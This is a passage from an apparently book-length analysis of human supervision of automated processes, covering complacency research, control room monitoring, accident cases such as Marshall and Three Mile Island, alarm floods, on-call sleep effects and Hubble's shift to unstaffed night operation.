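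In the original simulator, the gauges were at the edge of the screen, away from the steering task. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) later moved them to the centre and tested 12 people who were not pilots. On Moray's account, people should look more often at a gauge that takes less effort to check, and so detect more failures. Yet people whose automation had a constant reliability still monitored it poorly, which suggests that something besides the effort of moving their eyes was keeping their attention away.

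Eye tracking can support either side of the debate about complacency. In the drone experiment by Wickens and colleagues, pilots with a perfect aid looked at the gauges less than unaided pilots did. They still detected every failure, so it would be unfair to call them complacent.

*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) came closest to the comparison Moray wanted. Twenty-four participants ran a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. For each diagnosis, the experimenters knew which readings a person needed to verify it, and they recorded which ones each participant opened. Many participants checked too little, and those who checked least were the ones who followed a wrong diagnosis when the computer eventually gave one.

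That is good evidence that complacency in Moray's sense exists, at least if checking a few more readings was worth the time it took. It doesn't show how much of the missed detection in the flight simulator was due to complacency. A control room manager who finds that the night supervisor rarely opens the flow display faces the same uncertainty, and should work out how often it was worth opening before blaming the supervisor.

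### What helps

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also conclude that neither training nor instructions can prevent *automation bias*, in which people miss a problem because a decision aid hasn't pointed it out, or follow the aid when it is wrong. This bias affects teams as well as individuals, so a second person at the tank's control station may trust the same display.

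Changing the work has had better results. Mackworth let some of his watchers alternate half an hour at the clock with half an hour of rest, and their detection stayed near its starting level throughout. This needs two people for every post, which is expensive if the signals are rare. He also found that telephoning watchers halfway through the test to ask them to do even better restored their detection for a while.

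Occasional manual control can help too. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used the flight simulator again, over three half-hour sessions. During the first 40 minutes with automation, every group detected few of its failures. Some participants then managed the engine gauges by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed. They afterwards detected significantly more failures than participants whose automation had run without a break. Giving everyone the ten minutes worked about as well as giving them only to people who had been monitoring badly. The sessions were too short to show how long the benefit would last, or whether ten minutes would be enough in an eight-hour shift.

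A trainer can also let people experience failures in advance. During training, Bahner and colleagues had the computer give half their participants some wrong diagnoses. Those participants later checked its recommendations more thoroughly than the others, though some people still accepted a wrong one. Telling people that the computer might make mistakes was less effective than letting them see it make some. This fits the 1993 result, in which people watched an automatic system more closely when its performance visibly changed.

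Managers can keep staging practice failures after training. Suppose a manager arranges one harmless test on each eight-hour shift, such as a false flow reading that disagrees with the tank's level. In 1,000 hours, the supervisor would face 125 tests and, on the earlier assumption, about one real silent fault. The supervisor would have a reason to compare the readings every night, because there would nearly always be something to find.

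The tests would also measure q, the chance that a look finds a fault. If the supervisor found 100 of the 125 test faults, q would be about 0.8, with a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points. The manager could hardly learn q any other way, since waiting for 125 real faults would take more than 14 years.

However, the estimate holds only for faults that resemble the tests. If every test is a false flow reading, the supervisor may get quicker at spotting false flow readings but no better at noticing a leak. A test can also hide a real fault that begins at the same time, and a supervisor who has found a hundred planted discrepancies may take the next one for another test. The manager can reduce that risk by requiring the supervisor to treat every discrepancy as real until someone confirms that it was planted, but the supervisor then has to respond fully to each of the 125 tests.

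## The supervisor on site

A supervisor who compares the tank's flow and level readings every two or three hours spends about twenty minutes of an eight-hour shift doing it. Some of the remaining time also affects how many faults the supervisor finds and how quickly they act, though it is easy to leave out of a formula.

### A night at the control station

Suppose the night shift at the water tank begins at ten. At the handover, the supervisor going home explains that the factory will start drawing less water at two, that the pump alarm has been chattering since early evening, and that a technician has closed a hand valve for maintenance. The log should contain the same facts. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, notes that operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing.

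Between alarms, the supervisor regularly checks the displays for the level, both flows, the valve position and how each has changed since the last check. They may not touch a control for hours. Christine Mitchell, an engineer who spent years studying NASA's satellite controllers, still counts this monitoring as work. In *Task-Analytic Models of Human Operators*, she writes that a well-trained operator monitors by examining the readings systematically and periodically judging the state of the whole system.

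When an alarm sounds, the supervisor silences it, finds the reading that triggered it, checks that reading against another, acts, and writes down what happened. If the cause may be a jammed valve, someone has to go and look. Honeywell's *Best Practices for Information Presentation*, written for an industry group that tries to prevent plant accidents, describes how one job split into two: an "outside" operator who walks the plant, and an "inside" operator at the console who mostly watches and seldom intervenes directly.

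Computer screens have added tasks to the operator's job. O'Hara, Brown and colleagues, in *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety* (2002), separate a nuclear operator's primary tasks, monitoring and control, from secondary ones such as retrieving the right information from the computer. At Buncefield, nobody did the secondary task of bringing the window for Tank 912 to the front.

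### What nuclear operators do when nothing is wrong

In a field study, Roth and three colleagues watched operators at work in nuclear power stations and questioned many researchers' assumption that normal operation is placid and that watching it resembles Mackworth's clock. Roth describes the study in *Finishing the Interface Design*, and the fullest published account is Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000), *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye*. It covers two stations with different kinds of control room. Operators at both had the same difficulties and coped with them in the same ways.

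The hard part for the operators was picking out the few oddities that mattered, rather than spotting a faint signal against a quiet background. A large power station always has equipment under repair, instruments that read wrongly and tests in progress, so some alarms are lit and some readings look odd at any time. The meaning of a low flow depends on whether a technician has just closed a valve, so operators rely heavily on the handover and on telephone calls to the field.

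The operators also changed the control room to suit the night's work. They made important readings stand out, for example by leaving one chart recorder's door open in a row of closed ones. They reduced meaningless movement on the displays. They moved an alarm's set point close to the current value so that it would sound at a change they were waiting for, which gave them information the designers had not provided. A supervisor at the water tank could do the same by setting the low-level alarm to 5.8 metres before the factory's draw increases.

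This is good evidence that on-site supervisors can do much more than wait. The researchers studied how operators monitor and did not score them against a known list of faults, so a manager can't use the evidence to judge how many silent faults supervisors find. The tricks are also risky, because a supervisor who moves an alarm to seven metres for the night may forget to move it back. The next shift then has an alarm that sounds too early or, if it was a low-level alarm moved downwards, too late.

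### The case for having someone there

The usual argument for paying someone to sit at the control station has four steps:

1. Automated monitors miss some faults.
2. A person who is present notices some of the faults that the monitor misses.
3. A person who is present acts sooner than someone who has to be called, and already knows the situation.
4. Presence therefore prevents some harm that calling someone would not.

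Hardly anyone disputes that monitors miss faults. Mitchell calls automated control "brittle" because it works well in the conditions its designers specified but can fail badly outside them. Designers leave out some conditions because nobody foresaw them and others, she adds, because covering them would have cost too much. A company may therefore know about a gap and leave the operator to handle it.

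The conclusion needs more than the steps before it provide. A person on site may notice a silent fault that would have done no damage before morning, or act ten minutes sooner on a process that could have waited an hour. They may also do something harmful that nobody would have done in an empty room. What the manager wants to know is therefore

benefit of presence = harm that only a person on site prevents − harm that the person on site causes

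The last term looks like a formality until one reads accident reports.

### Seventeen hours in Edmonton

At 5:58 p.m. on Sunday 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline 30 inches across broke open near Marshall, Michigan. Its owner, Enbridge, controlled it from Edmonton, Canada, about 1,500 miles away. The staff were at the control station throughout, but none of them could have seen or smelled the oil.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (2012) reconstructed what the operators and their leak-detection analyst did when a pipeline broke in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release*. The line broke during the last stage of a planned shutdown. Pressure near the break dropped, and within minutes the leak-detection software raised alarms. But a shutdown can also leave a pocket of vapour in a pipe, known as column separation, which lowers the pressure and disrupts the software's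 calculation. The analyst, who interpreted the software for the operators, attributed the alarms to column separation, and the operators accepted this explanation.

The mistake lasted because the remedy for column separation is to pump in more oil. The night shift restarted the line at about four in the morning and ran it for roughly an hour. Far more oil went in than came out, and the alarms returned. To someone who believed there was a vapour pocket, this suggested that the pocket was large. They stopped, discussed it, and tried again at 7:20 for about half an hour.

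Enbridge required staff to shut the line down if they could not explain an abnormal condition within ten minutes, but the Safety Board found that they had become used to exceeding the limit. Residents of Marshall had been calling the emergency services about a smell since Sunday evening, but nobody connected their calls with the pipeline. At 11:17 on Monday morning, more than 17 hours after the break, an employee of a local gas company rang Edmonton to report oil on the ground. About 840,000 gallons had escaped, 81% of it during the two restarts.

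The monitor detected this fault almost at once, so it was not a silent one. In one way, that makes the case stronger evidence against the claim that people notice what monitors miss. The staff had several independent signs of a leak, including zero pressure and a large volume of missing oil, and they still did not find the right explanation. This failure falls under *a*, the chance that the supervisor acts on a true alarm.

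The restarts also make it possible to estimate the harm caused by having a person on site. The pumps were already stopping when the pipe broke. If everyone in Edmonton had gone home after the shutdown and the line had stayed off until Monday afternoon, roughly a fifth of the oil that spilled would have escaped. A program that restarted the line on schedule could have done as much damage as the night shift. But a simple automatic version of the company's own rule, one that stopped the pumps after ten minutes of unexplained leak alarms, would have cut the pumping from about ninety minutes to twenty.

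One accident can't establish how often staff misread alarms, and judging them by investigated accidents is unfair, because the Safety Board seldom reports on a leak that an operator catches in five minutes. The Marshall accident does show that a fault of that size can go unrecognised while trained people are watching.

### Taking over from the machine

The third step of the argument is that a person at the control station can reach the controls sooner than someone at home and already knows the situation. The first part is obviously true, but the second depends on what the person has been doing.

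Designers leave the operator to rescue the process when the automation fails. Bainbridge's paper explains why the operator may not be able to do this. The rescue takes more skill than ordinary running, but the operator gets less practice than before. The people who supervised the first automated plants had once run similar plants by hand and could draw on that experience. Bainbridge pointed out that their successors would not have it.

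A good controller can also hide a fault while it develops. Suppose the tank begins to leak, slowly at first, while the factory draws its usual 20 litres a second. The supply valve can deliver at most 30, and K, the strength of the controller's reaction, is 50 litres a second for each metre of error. By the time the leak reaches 10 litres a second, the level has fallen only 20 centimetres, because the controller has kept opening the valve. After that the valve can open no further, and the controller can no longer slow the fall. Somebody turning the valve by hand would have noticed much earlier that they had to open it wider every hour. A supervisor can notice this too, but only from the valve position, since the level hardly moves.

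In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how well people take over when automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with an expert system whose role ranged from none to full control. When the system failed, people who had been out of the loop took longer to decide. They had seen the relevant information about as well as those who worked by hand, but understood it less well. Endsley and Kiris attribute the difference mainly to passively watching a solution instead of actively working on the problem. The later experiment with moving boxes gave the opposite result for awareness at high levels of automation, so the effect does not always occur.

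Neither Bainbridge nor this experiment quite answers the manager's question, though, because both compare a supervisor with someone who runs the process by hand. The manager has to compare a supervisor with someone asleep at home, whose skills fade just as fast and who knows nothing about the last six hours. The person on site normally has an advantage, unless what they think they know is wrong.

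At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, opened and failed to close again, and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room went out, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had shut. They acted on this belief for more than two hours and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water because the reactor seemed to have too much. At 6:22 a shift supervisor, who had missed the first two hours and so had no earlier explanation to defend, had the operators close a second valve in the same line, which stopped the leak.

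In some processes, people have no time to recover from being out of the loop. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, discuss the US Army's Patriot missile system, which can select and engage incoming missiles automatically while its crew monitors it. In this mode, it successfully engaged ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars. It also misclassified friendly aircraft as threats, particularly in 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, while the crews were at their consoles. The water tank takes 83 minutes to overflow after its alarm, which is ample time for an operator to spend Bainbridge's quarter of an hour getting a feel for the process, but a Patriot crew has far less time than that.

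Hawley and colleagues blame the familiar out-of-the-loop problems, but they don't conclude that the crew should leave. They see supervising as a different job from operating, so it needs its own displays, aids, and methods of selecting and training people.

### Better displays

Displays are the remedy with the most direct evidence, much of it from satellite control rooms. Controllers there watch the data that arrive during a pass, the period when a satellite is in contact with a ground station. Many control rooms gave each sensor its own display, so controllers had to combine the readings into an overall picture themselves.

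Mitchell's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed a display called GT-IMaC around the checks a controller has to make, so that monitoring would be less passive. Eight NASA controllers tried this display and a copy of the existing one, over eight simulated scenarios of about ten minutes each. Each scenario contained eight faults, a control task and some record keeping. According to the group's final report, Mitchell (1999), *Intelligent Command and Control Systems For Satellite Ground Operations*, the controllers made significantly fewer errors in carrying out procedures with the new display, and all eight preferred it.

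Its account of fault detection appears to contain a mistake. It gives detection times as significantly "higher" and detection rates as "lower" with the new display, which would mean the controllers found fewer faults and took longer to find them. But the preceding sentence and the report's overview both describe consistently better performance, and the abstract of the original paper, Thurman (1997), *The Interactive Monitoring and Control (IMaC) Design Methodology*, reports "superior operator performance". "Higher" and "lower" were probably swapped, in which case the controllers found more faults and did so faster.

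Mitchell also claims that the display allowed one person to do the work of two. The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it compared two displays rather than two crew sizes. An earlier project came closer by comparing a controller who had a computer assistant, called GT-MOCA, with the standard two-person team. Their performance did not differ significantly, but so few controllers were available that a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

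The experiment presented eight faults in ten minutes, or one every 75 seconds, so it tested how well people find faults when faults are frequent. A night supervisor may wait weeks for a fault, and a display that helps people find frequent faults may not keep them watching for rare ones.

Another of the group's displays, GT-FIXIT, let controllers search the records of past faults. In NASA's satellite control rooms, the whole staff changed about once a year and the records had been kept on clipboards in a different room, in date order, so controllers often treated an old problem as a new one. The group tested GT-FIXIT with eight certified controllers, each paired with a member of the research team. The controllers detected faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately than with their usual tools. Such a system improves supervision, but someone on call could use it as easily as someone on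 site.

### Training and colleagues

Bainbridge recommends simulators because nobody can practise an emergency on a real plant, but she warns that an instructor can't simulate a fault nobody has thought of. Training should therefore teach general ways to investigate a strange reading as well as set responses to known faults. Her last irony is that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because it gives its operators the least practice.

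The Safety Board named inadequate training of the control room staff among the causes of the long delay at Marshall. The staff understood leaks individually but failed as a team, because the operators deferred to the analyst, the analyst considered only what he could learn from his software, and each shift passed its explanation on to the next. In 2017 the US pipeline regulator added a requirement that companies train control room staff together with the other people they would work with in an emergency.

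A second person helps for the same reason as a second sensor, and has the same limits. If two supervisors each have a 30% chance of finding a silent fault, and they look independently, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51

If one of them says "it's only column separation" before the other has looked, the figure may stay close to 0.3. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear stations added a shift technical advisor, an engineer who assesses an accident independently of the operators. A control room that can't afford another post could get some of the same benefit by having the incoming supervisor look at the trends and form an opinion before hearing the outgoing supervisor's.

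### When the alarms come all at once

A supervisor's knowledge is most valuable in the first minutes of a serious fault, but the alarm system can make that knowledge nearly impossible to use. One failure sets off others, each with its own alarm. If the tank's supply pump stops, the supervisor gets alarms for the pump, low pressure, low flow and eventually low level, though only the first needs a response. In a refinery or power station, the same effect produces an alarm flood. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

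Britain's standard example is the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, where an explosion injured 26 people on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm had upset the plant about five hours earlier, and a valve that the control system showed as open was shut. According to the Health and Safety Executive's report, the two operators received 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes before the explosion, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. At a minute and a half per alarm, one person would have needed nearly seven hours to deal with them.

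The British equipment users' association EEMUA publishes guidance on how many alarms one operator can handle, in its *Publication 191*.

| Situation | Alarms per operator | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Steady running, long-term average | Fewer than 1 in ten minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| | 1 in five minutes | Manageable |
| | 1 in two minutes | Likely to be too demanding |
| | More than 1 a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
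| First ten minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |
| | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| | More than 100 | Excessive; the operator is likely to stop using the alarms |

The American standard ISA-18.2 similarly treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as the start of a flood. These figures are practitioners' rules of thumb. A plant with 140 alarms a day meets the strictest target for the average alarm rate in steady running, even if 100 of them arrive within ten minutes.

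Engineers can reduce a flood of alarms by making one alarm suppress those that follow from it. When a pump stops, for example, the program withholds the low-flow alarm. But if a pipe breaks while the pump is off, the program also withholds the alarm that would have revealed the break. Someone then has to notice the break from the displays, so the designer still wants a supervisor who isn't busy answering many other alarms.

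### How many people the rules require

Some regulators set minimum staffing instead of leaving the choice to the manager. Section 50.54(m) of the US nuclear regulations requires a power station with one operating reactor to have at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift, all licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Whenever the reactor is running, a senior operator must be in the control room and another licensed person must be at the controls.

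An operator who must be "at the controls" cannot supervise on call, however good the automation. The rule also allows, at least in principle, for one of the operators to be wrong. But it specifies only where people must be and what qualifications they must hold, and neither guarantees that they will look at the right reading. Under the Commission's separate rules on fatigue, an operator may work up to 16 hours in any 24, eight times as long as Mackworth's test.

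The US pipeline rule sets no minimum number of staff. Instead, companies have to check at least once a year how much work each person at the console gets, and make sure that person has enough time to analyse alarms and react to them. This comes closer to what matters, but the company does its own measuring, and it is much harder for an inspector to judge whether one person has enough time than to count two people in a room.

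### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can also protect a machine's reputation, whether or not anyone intended it, much as the crumple zone of a car protects the people inside during a crash. When an automated system fails, the public and the courts blame the nearest person, who may have had little control over what happened.

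Three Mile Island is one of her examples. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes. The operators did make some, but they were working with a misleading light and a flood of alarms that other people had chosen. If supervisors absorb blame in this way, a company has a reason other than safety to keep one on duty, and less reason to improve the displays.

A death in Tempe, Arizona, fits her argument less well. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, who was behind the wheel, had been watching a television programme on her phone. The Safety Board found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force, so Vasquez was not powerless to prevent it. The Board also criticised Uber for doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop watching a machine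 that usually works. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Elish's charge applies most fully to a supervisor who watches carefully but whose instruments provide no useful information. Suppose the water tank has no flow meters and its level transmitter sticks at six metres. The night supervisor checks the screen every hour and writes "6.0" in the log each time, while the tank fills and overflows. The log, signed by the supervisor, then shows that he or she was on duty and recorded a normal level during the overflow.

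## On-call and lights-out operation

Staffing one seat at a control station around the clock takes more than four people, since a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them. A company can avoid most of that cost by staffing the station only during the day and having the alarm program contact an engineer if something goes wrong after hours. This arrangement is on-call because the engineer has a duty to respond, and lights-out because the control station is empty. The two terms are easy to confuse because they so often apply together.

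### An obligation and an empty room

Either can exist without the other.

| | Someone has to respond when called | Nobody has to respond |
|---|---|---|
| People at the control station | The Hubble Space Telescope before June 2011, with controllers at the consoles and systems engineers on call | A night supervisor at the water tank with nobody to ring |
| Control station empty | Hubble at night after June 2011; the engine room of many merchant ships at night | The tank left to run until the morning shift |

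Some people on call stay near their work. *On-call work and health* (Nicol and Botterill, 2004), a review of medical research, describes trainee doctors who sleep at the hospital while on call. A ship's engineer on call also sleeps a short walk from the engine.

Mitchell defines lights-out automation as a system that runs unattended and pages an operator if an error occurs. *Lights-Out* (Böcker, Biggins and Schmeing, 2025) also uses the term for a satellite control centre whose staff are on call overnight. But Mitchell counts an automated satellite contact as a success only if nobody had to step in during it, so a system that meets her definition of lights-out can still fail this test every night.

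A staffed station can also work rather like an on-call one. Staff at Kongsberg Satellite Services, a Norwegian company with more than 350 antennas, used to check almost every satellite contact by hand. Wegener (2025), in *From 1 to 10 million yearly satellite connections*, expected the company to handle over four million contacts that year, or more than 450 an hour. The company is therefore moving its staff from watching contacts to handling incidents that software reports. They still work on site, so they don't have to travel in to respond, but they depend on the alarms much as an on-call engineer at home does.

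### From the alarm to the repair

An on-call response takes more steps than a response at the console. The monitor raises an alarm, and another program sends a message. The engineer acknowledges it, looks at the readings from home, travels to the site if necessary, and makes the repair. The response prevents harm only if

notification + acknowledgement + remote look + travel + repair < time from alarm to harm

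If the tank's supply valve jams, the tank overflows 83 minutes after the high-level alarm. Suppose the message takes one minute to arrive, and the engineer answers in five, spends ten checking the readings, drives for 40, and closes the hand valve in 15. The total is 71 minutes, which leaves 12 to spare. But if the engineer sleeps through the message, and the program waits 15 minutes before trying a colleague who lives equally far away, the total is 86 minutes and the tank overflows.

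A designer can have the program contact people in turn or all at once. Burley, Gouler and colleagues report in *Automation of Hubble Space Telescope Mission Operations* that Hubble's alert system contacts people on a list one by one until somebody acknowledges. The control centre for Heinrich Hertz, a German communications satellite, always notifies at least two people, according to Böcker and colleagues.

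Suppose each engineer has a 90% chance of answering within 15 minutes, independently of the other. If the program contacts them in turn, 15 minutes apart, somebody answers within 15 minutes 90% of the time and within half an hour 99% of the time. If it contacts both at once, somebody answers within 15 minutes 99% of the time. But every alarm then disturbs two people, while contacting them in turn disturbs the second engineer only one time in ten. Each may also assume that the other is dealing with the alarm, so both need to see who has acknowledged it.

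The 99% figure holds only if the two failures are independent, and they aren't if both telephones use the same mobile network and it goes down. The Heinrich Hertz team installed four devices for sending text messages, two in each of two distant control centres, and spread them over different German networks. Hubble's on-call staff carried phones on two networks. From October 2010 they also took part in weekly paging tests, so everyone had practised answering pages long before the first unstaffed night.

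Checking remotely shortens the response most when the operator can also fix the problem remotely. At Heinrich Hertz the operator often can't, because the satellite also carries a military payload and some of its data are classified. Beer, Biggins and Moorhouse (2025), in *Heinrich Hertz Lights Out Geostationary Operations*, explain that the text message gives only the severity of the event. From home, the operator can see the unclassified readings on displays much like those in the control room and can request tasks from an approved list, but can't send commands directly to the satellite. If the list doesn't contain the right task, the operator has to drive in.

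The tank's owner faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Letting an engineer close a motorised valve from bed would save 40 minutes of driving, but it would also let anyone who stole the engineer's password close the valve.

### Sleeping next to the alarm

On many merchant ships, nobody is in the engine room at night. An engineer on watch duty goes to bed, and an automatic alarm wakes them if the machinery malfunctions. Because the engineer lives on board and does not have to drive to work when called, ships are a good place to see how on-call duty itself affects the person who does it.

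Torsvall (1987), in *Sleep at sea*, asked 49 Swedish engineer officers on container ships to keep a sleep diary for a tour of one to three months. They had watch duty every two to four nights, or 40% of their nights at sea. Alarms disturbed 15% of all nights. If the alarms woke only the officer on duty, they disturbed more than a third of watch nights.

Watch duty cut the officers' sleep by about an hour and a half and left them less rested, particularly when alarms sounded. They rated watch nights as disturbed even when no alarm had sounded, and felt more uneasy on those nights.

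Diaries can't show whether uneasy people slept worse or just remembered the night that way, so in 1988 Torsvall and Åkerstedt recorded the brain activity and heart rate of ship's engineers. Nicol and Botterill describe a study of this kind with five Swedish engineers. When on call, the engineers had less deep sleep, less rapid-eye-movement sleep (when people dream most), and a faster heartbeat than on normal nights. Many of these changes appeared before an alarm had woken them. Five people is a very small sample, but the recordings are consistent with the diaries of the 49.

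On-call workers in other occupations report similar trouble. In a survey of 198 American train drivers, those on call had more difficulty falling and staying asleep. Only a quarter of the drivers approached took part, and poor sleepers may have been more likely to reply. Among 53 British organ transplant coordinators, 68% said their time on call had a bad effect on their time off.

To separate the effect of waiting for a call from the effect of being woken, some experimenters tell people before bedtime that they are on call and then let them sleep. Wuyts, De Valck and colleagues did this with 16 healthy sleepers in *Effects of pre-sleep simulated on-call instructions on subsequent sleep*. *The Impact of on-Call Work for Partners’ Sleep* reports that sleep can suffer even without calls, and attributes this to uncertainty about whether a call will come and what it will require, and to worry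 about missing it. It also estimates that 17% to 25% of workers in Australia, the United States and Europe have some on-call duty.

An engineer can have a bad night on call even if the monitor never gives a false alarm. Reducing the number of duty nights may help more than reducing false alarms. In surveys in 1987 and 1990, British family doctors ranked night calls among their two most stressful duties. By 1998 night calls had fallen to twelfth out of 14 sources of stress. In between, many doctors had formed cooperatives of ten or more that could share the calls. The researchers thought the cooperatives were the likely explanation, but the surveys can't prove this, and about half the doctors approached in 1987 and 1998 didn't reply.

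This is an argument against always notifying two people. In a team of eight with one person on call each night, each member is on call one night in eight. With two on call, that rises to one night in four, which is close to the Swedish engineers' schedule.

An on-call engineer may also have to make a decision within minutes of waking, when most people are still groggy, a state sleep researchers call sleep inertia. It is hard to say how much worse an engineer's decisions are in the middle of the night. Nicol and Botterill describe the evidence on sleep loss and job performance as unclear, citing mixed results from studies of tired trainee doctors but also a survey in which 86% of anaesthetists reported errors caused by fatigue. In the three laboratory studies behind *Are Individuals with Low Trait Anxiety Better Suited to On-Call Work?*, each with 24 people, the call came only at the end of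 eight hours in bed. That is a much gentler test than waking someone partway through the night to decide whether to shut down a plant.

A company can reduce the risk without waiting for better evidence. The message can include a safe first action that the engineer chose while awake, such as closing the supply valve, so that the diagnosis can wait. The company can also send a taxi, since an engineer who is too sleepy to interpret a trend graph probably can't drive safely.

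### Which alarms should wake someone

People who run software services commonly follow the rule that an alarm should page someone only if that person needs to act. The process industries similarly define an alarm as a condition that requires a response. But a supervisor at the console loses only a minute or two to an unnecessary alarm, while an engineer in bed may lose an hour's sleep.

The two threshold settings for the tank's alarm program show how much this matters. Suppose the station is empty outside working hours, which is 128 hours a week, and a fault still occurs once every 1,000 hours on average.

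| Over one year of nights and weekends | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for real faults | 6 or 7 | About 6 |
| False calls | About 133 | About 13 |
| Faults the monitor misses | 1 every 15 years | 1 every 2 years |

The lower threshold would wake someone with a false alarm more than twice a week. Few engineers would tolerate that for long, and some would start to ignore the alarms. The higher threshold would disturb them less, but the faults it misses can last until morning or, on a weekend, until Monday.

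Raising a threshold is a crude way to apply the paging rule because it ignores what each alarm is for. It is better to base paging on how long the process can go without a response after the alarm.

| If harm would come | The designer should |
|---|---|
| After the next shift arrives | Leave a message for the morning |
| Before the next shift, but after an on-call engineer could fix it | Page the engineer |
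| Before an on-call engineer could fix it | Automate the response or keep someone on site |

A low battery in the tank's backup transmitter belongs in the top row, and a jammed supply valve belongs in the middle one. If the tank stood above a hospital's electrical room and could overflow in ten minutes, an engineer paged from 40 minutes away would arrive too late to prevent it. A fault's row can also depend on the day, because a fault that can safely wait from Tuesday evening until Wednesday morning may not be safe to leave from Friday until Monday.

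### How Hubble's controllers stopped working nights

In late 2006, budget forecasts showed that the staff who operated the Hubble Space Telescope would have to shrink by about half. NASA had kept people at the consoles around the clock since the telescope's launch, with four controllers on each shift and two more people looking after the ground computers. On 13 June 2011, the control centre switched to staffing the consoles eight hours a day, five days a week.

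Sceptics on the team said that Hubble had not been designed for automated operation and that an earlier attempt had failed. Each day the controllers managed 20 to 25 contacts through relay satellites, sent up new instructions about four times, and collected tracking data about eight times. They also monitored more than 3,900 readings, many of which regularly went outside their normal limits for harmless reasons that experienced controllers knew.

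The team began by separating what the telescope needed from what people were used to. Engineers expected to hear immediately about every problem, but many were minor. Managers received reports that were never more than an hour old, for no strong reason. Controllers acted at once to save any data at risk, though they could often have recovered it within 24 hours.

The necessary work then had to continue without them.

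| Job | With controllers on duty | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Running each contact | Controllers followed written procedures | A program follows a flight plan and makes a new one when the relay schedule changes |
| Sending instructions to the payload computer | They had about 3.5 hours to get each set of instructions to the telescope | They have about 24 hours |
| Saving recorded data | Controllers worked out what to download and sent the commands | One program downloads the data, and another predicts losses days ahead |
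| Checking readings | Controllers recognised the harmless oddities | Rules state how long a reading must stay outside its limits before it raises an alert |
| Knowing the telescope's state | Each shift briefed the next | Staff can open status pages on a phone |

The change from 3.5 hours to 24 is especially relevant to on-call work. If new instructions arrive too late, the telescope enters safe mode, a protective state that interrupts observations. The payload computer had little memory, so the controllers could send its instructions only shortly before it needed them. Engineers found a way to store them in the telescope's main computer first. They also extended the main computer's window from about four hours to 12.

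An alert now goes out if the instructions haven't arrived five and a half hours before the window closes, so that somebody can wake up, drive in and send them by hand. The team gave the telescope a longer safe hold time to allow for the engineers' journey to the control centre.

The team also tested the automation before relying on it. For eight months it ran the routine work while controllers stayed on duty around the clock, ready to take over. In a two-day rehearsal on a detailed simulator, the team introduced faults into both the telescope and the ground systems and timed how quickly on-call staff responded.

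After a year, about 0.1% of observations had lost any data, against an agreed limit of 1%, and most of those losses did not affect the science. Burley and colleagues detected no loss of skill among the operators. Staffing eight hours a day on weekdays covers 40 of the week's 168 hours, which cuts staffed time by 76%. The flight operations staff had shrunk by 75%.

Only some of the alerts followed the paging rule. About three-quarters came from the ground computers and network, and most of those resulted from planned maintenance such as security scans and restarts. When the telescope entered safe mode, it could set off more than 100 alerts, each of which would go down the list of people until somebody answered. The team later had the system combine these into one message with a link to the full list of alerts. Burley and colleagues concluded that the number of pages was low enough to continue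 indefinitely.

Some operators still sat at the consoles during the day, watching the automation. Managers had to tell them explicitly that they could go back to their offices and that nobody expected them to know every detail of what the telescope was doing. They then stopped supervising it continuously in the daytime as well.

Burley and several colleagues held senior posts on the project, so they were reporting on their own success. The data-loss figure is still good evidence that automation handled the routine work, because every missing observation leaves a countable gap. It is weaker evidence about rare, dangerous faults, since one year may not include any. The operators still ran the telescope by hand occasionally, which may explain why they kept their skills.

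### Genie

The term "lights-out" comes from factories, where machines that run by themselves at night don't need lighting. Mitchell compares NASA's first attempt at lights-out satellite control with the car industry's automation in the 1980s. NASA planned to eliminate the night shift first and then leave satellites unattended over whole weekends.

NASA's satellites often kept working after their initial funding ran out. SAMPEX, a small science satellite, was initially funded for 18 months but was still collecting data years later. So NASA wanted to cut the cost of operating such satellites after their planned lives by 70%, and most of that cost was staff. In 1994 it introduced Genie, a program meant to run SAMPEX's contacts with a ground station without anyone present.

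Mitchell's group observed Genie in the control room in February 1996 and again in June 1997. The same researcher attended every pass, took notes, and afterwards asked the operators to explain what had gone wrong. Computer logs recorded what Genie and the control system did. Altogether, the researcher saw 37 passes in which the operators could have used Genie.

| How the operators used Genie | Passes |
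|---|---|
| Not at all, because of a limitation they saw in advance | 7 |
| As an adviser | 11 |
| Fully automatically | 19 |

All 19 passes in the first study needed human intervention while in progress, so none met the lights-out goal. NASA was so shocked that it had the study repeated after the operators had gained more than another year of experience. Mitchell called the results of the second study's 18 passes "remarkably similar", and the kinds of problem did not differ significantly between the studies. With so few passes, though, only a large improvement would have been statistically detectable.

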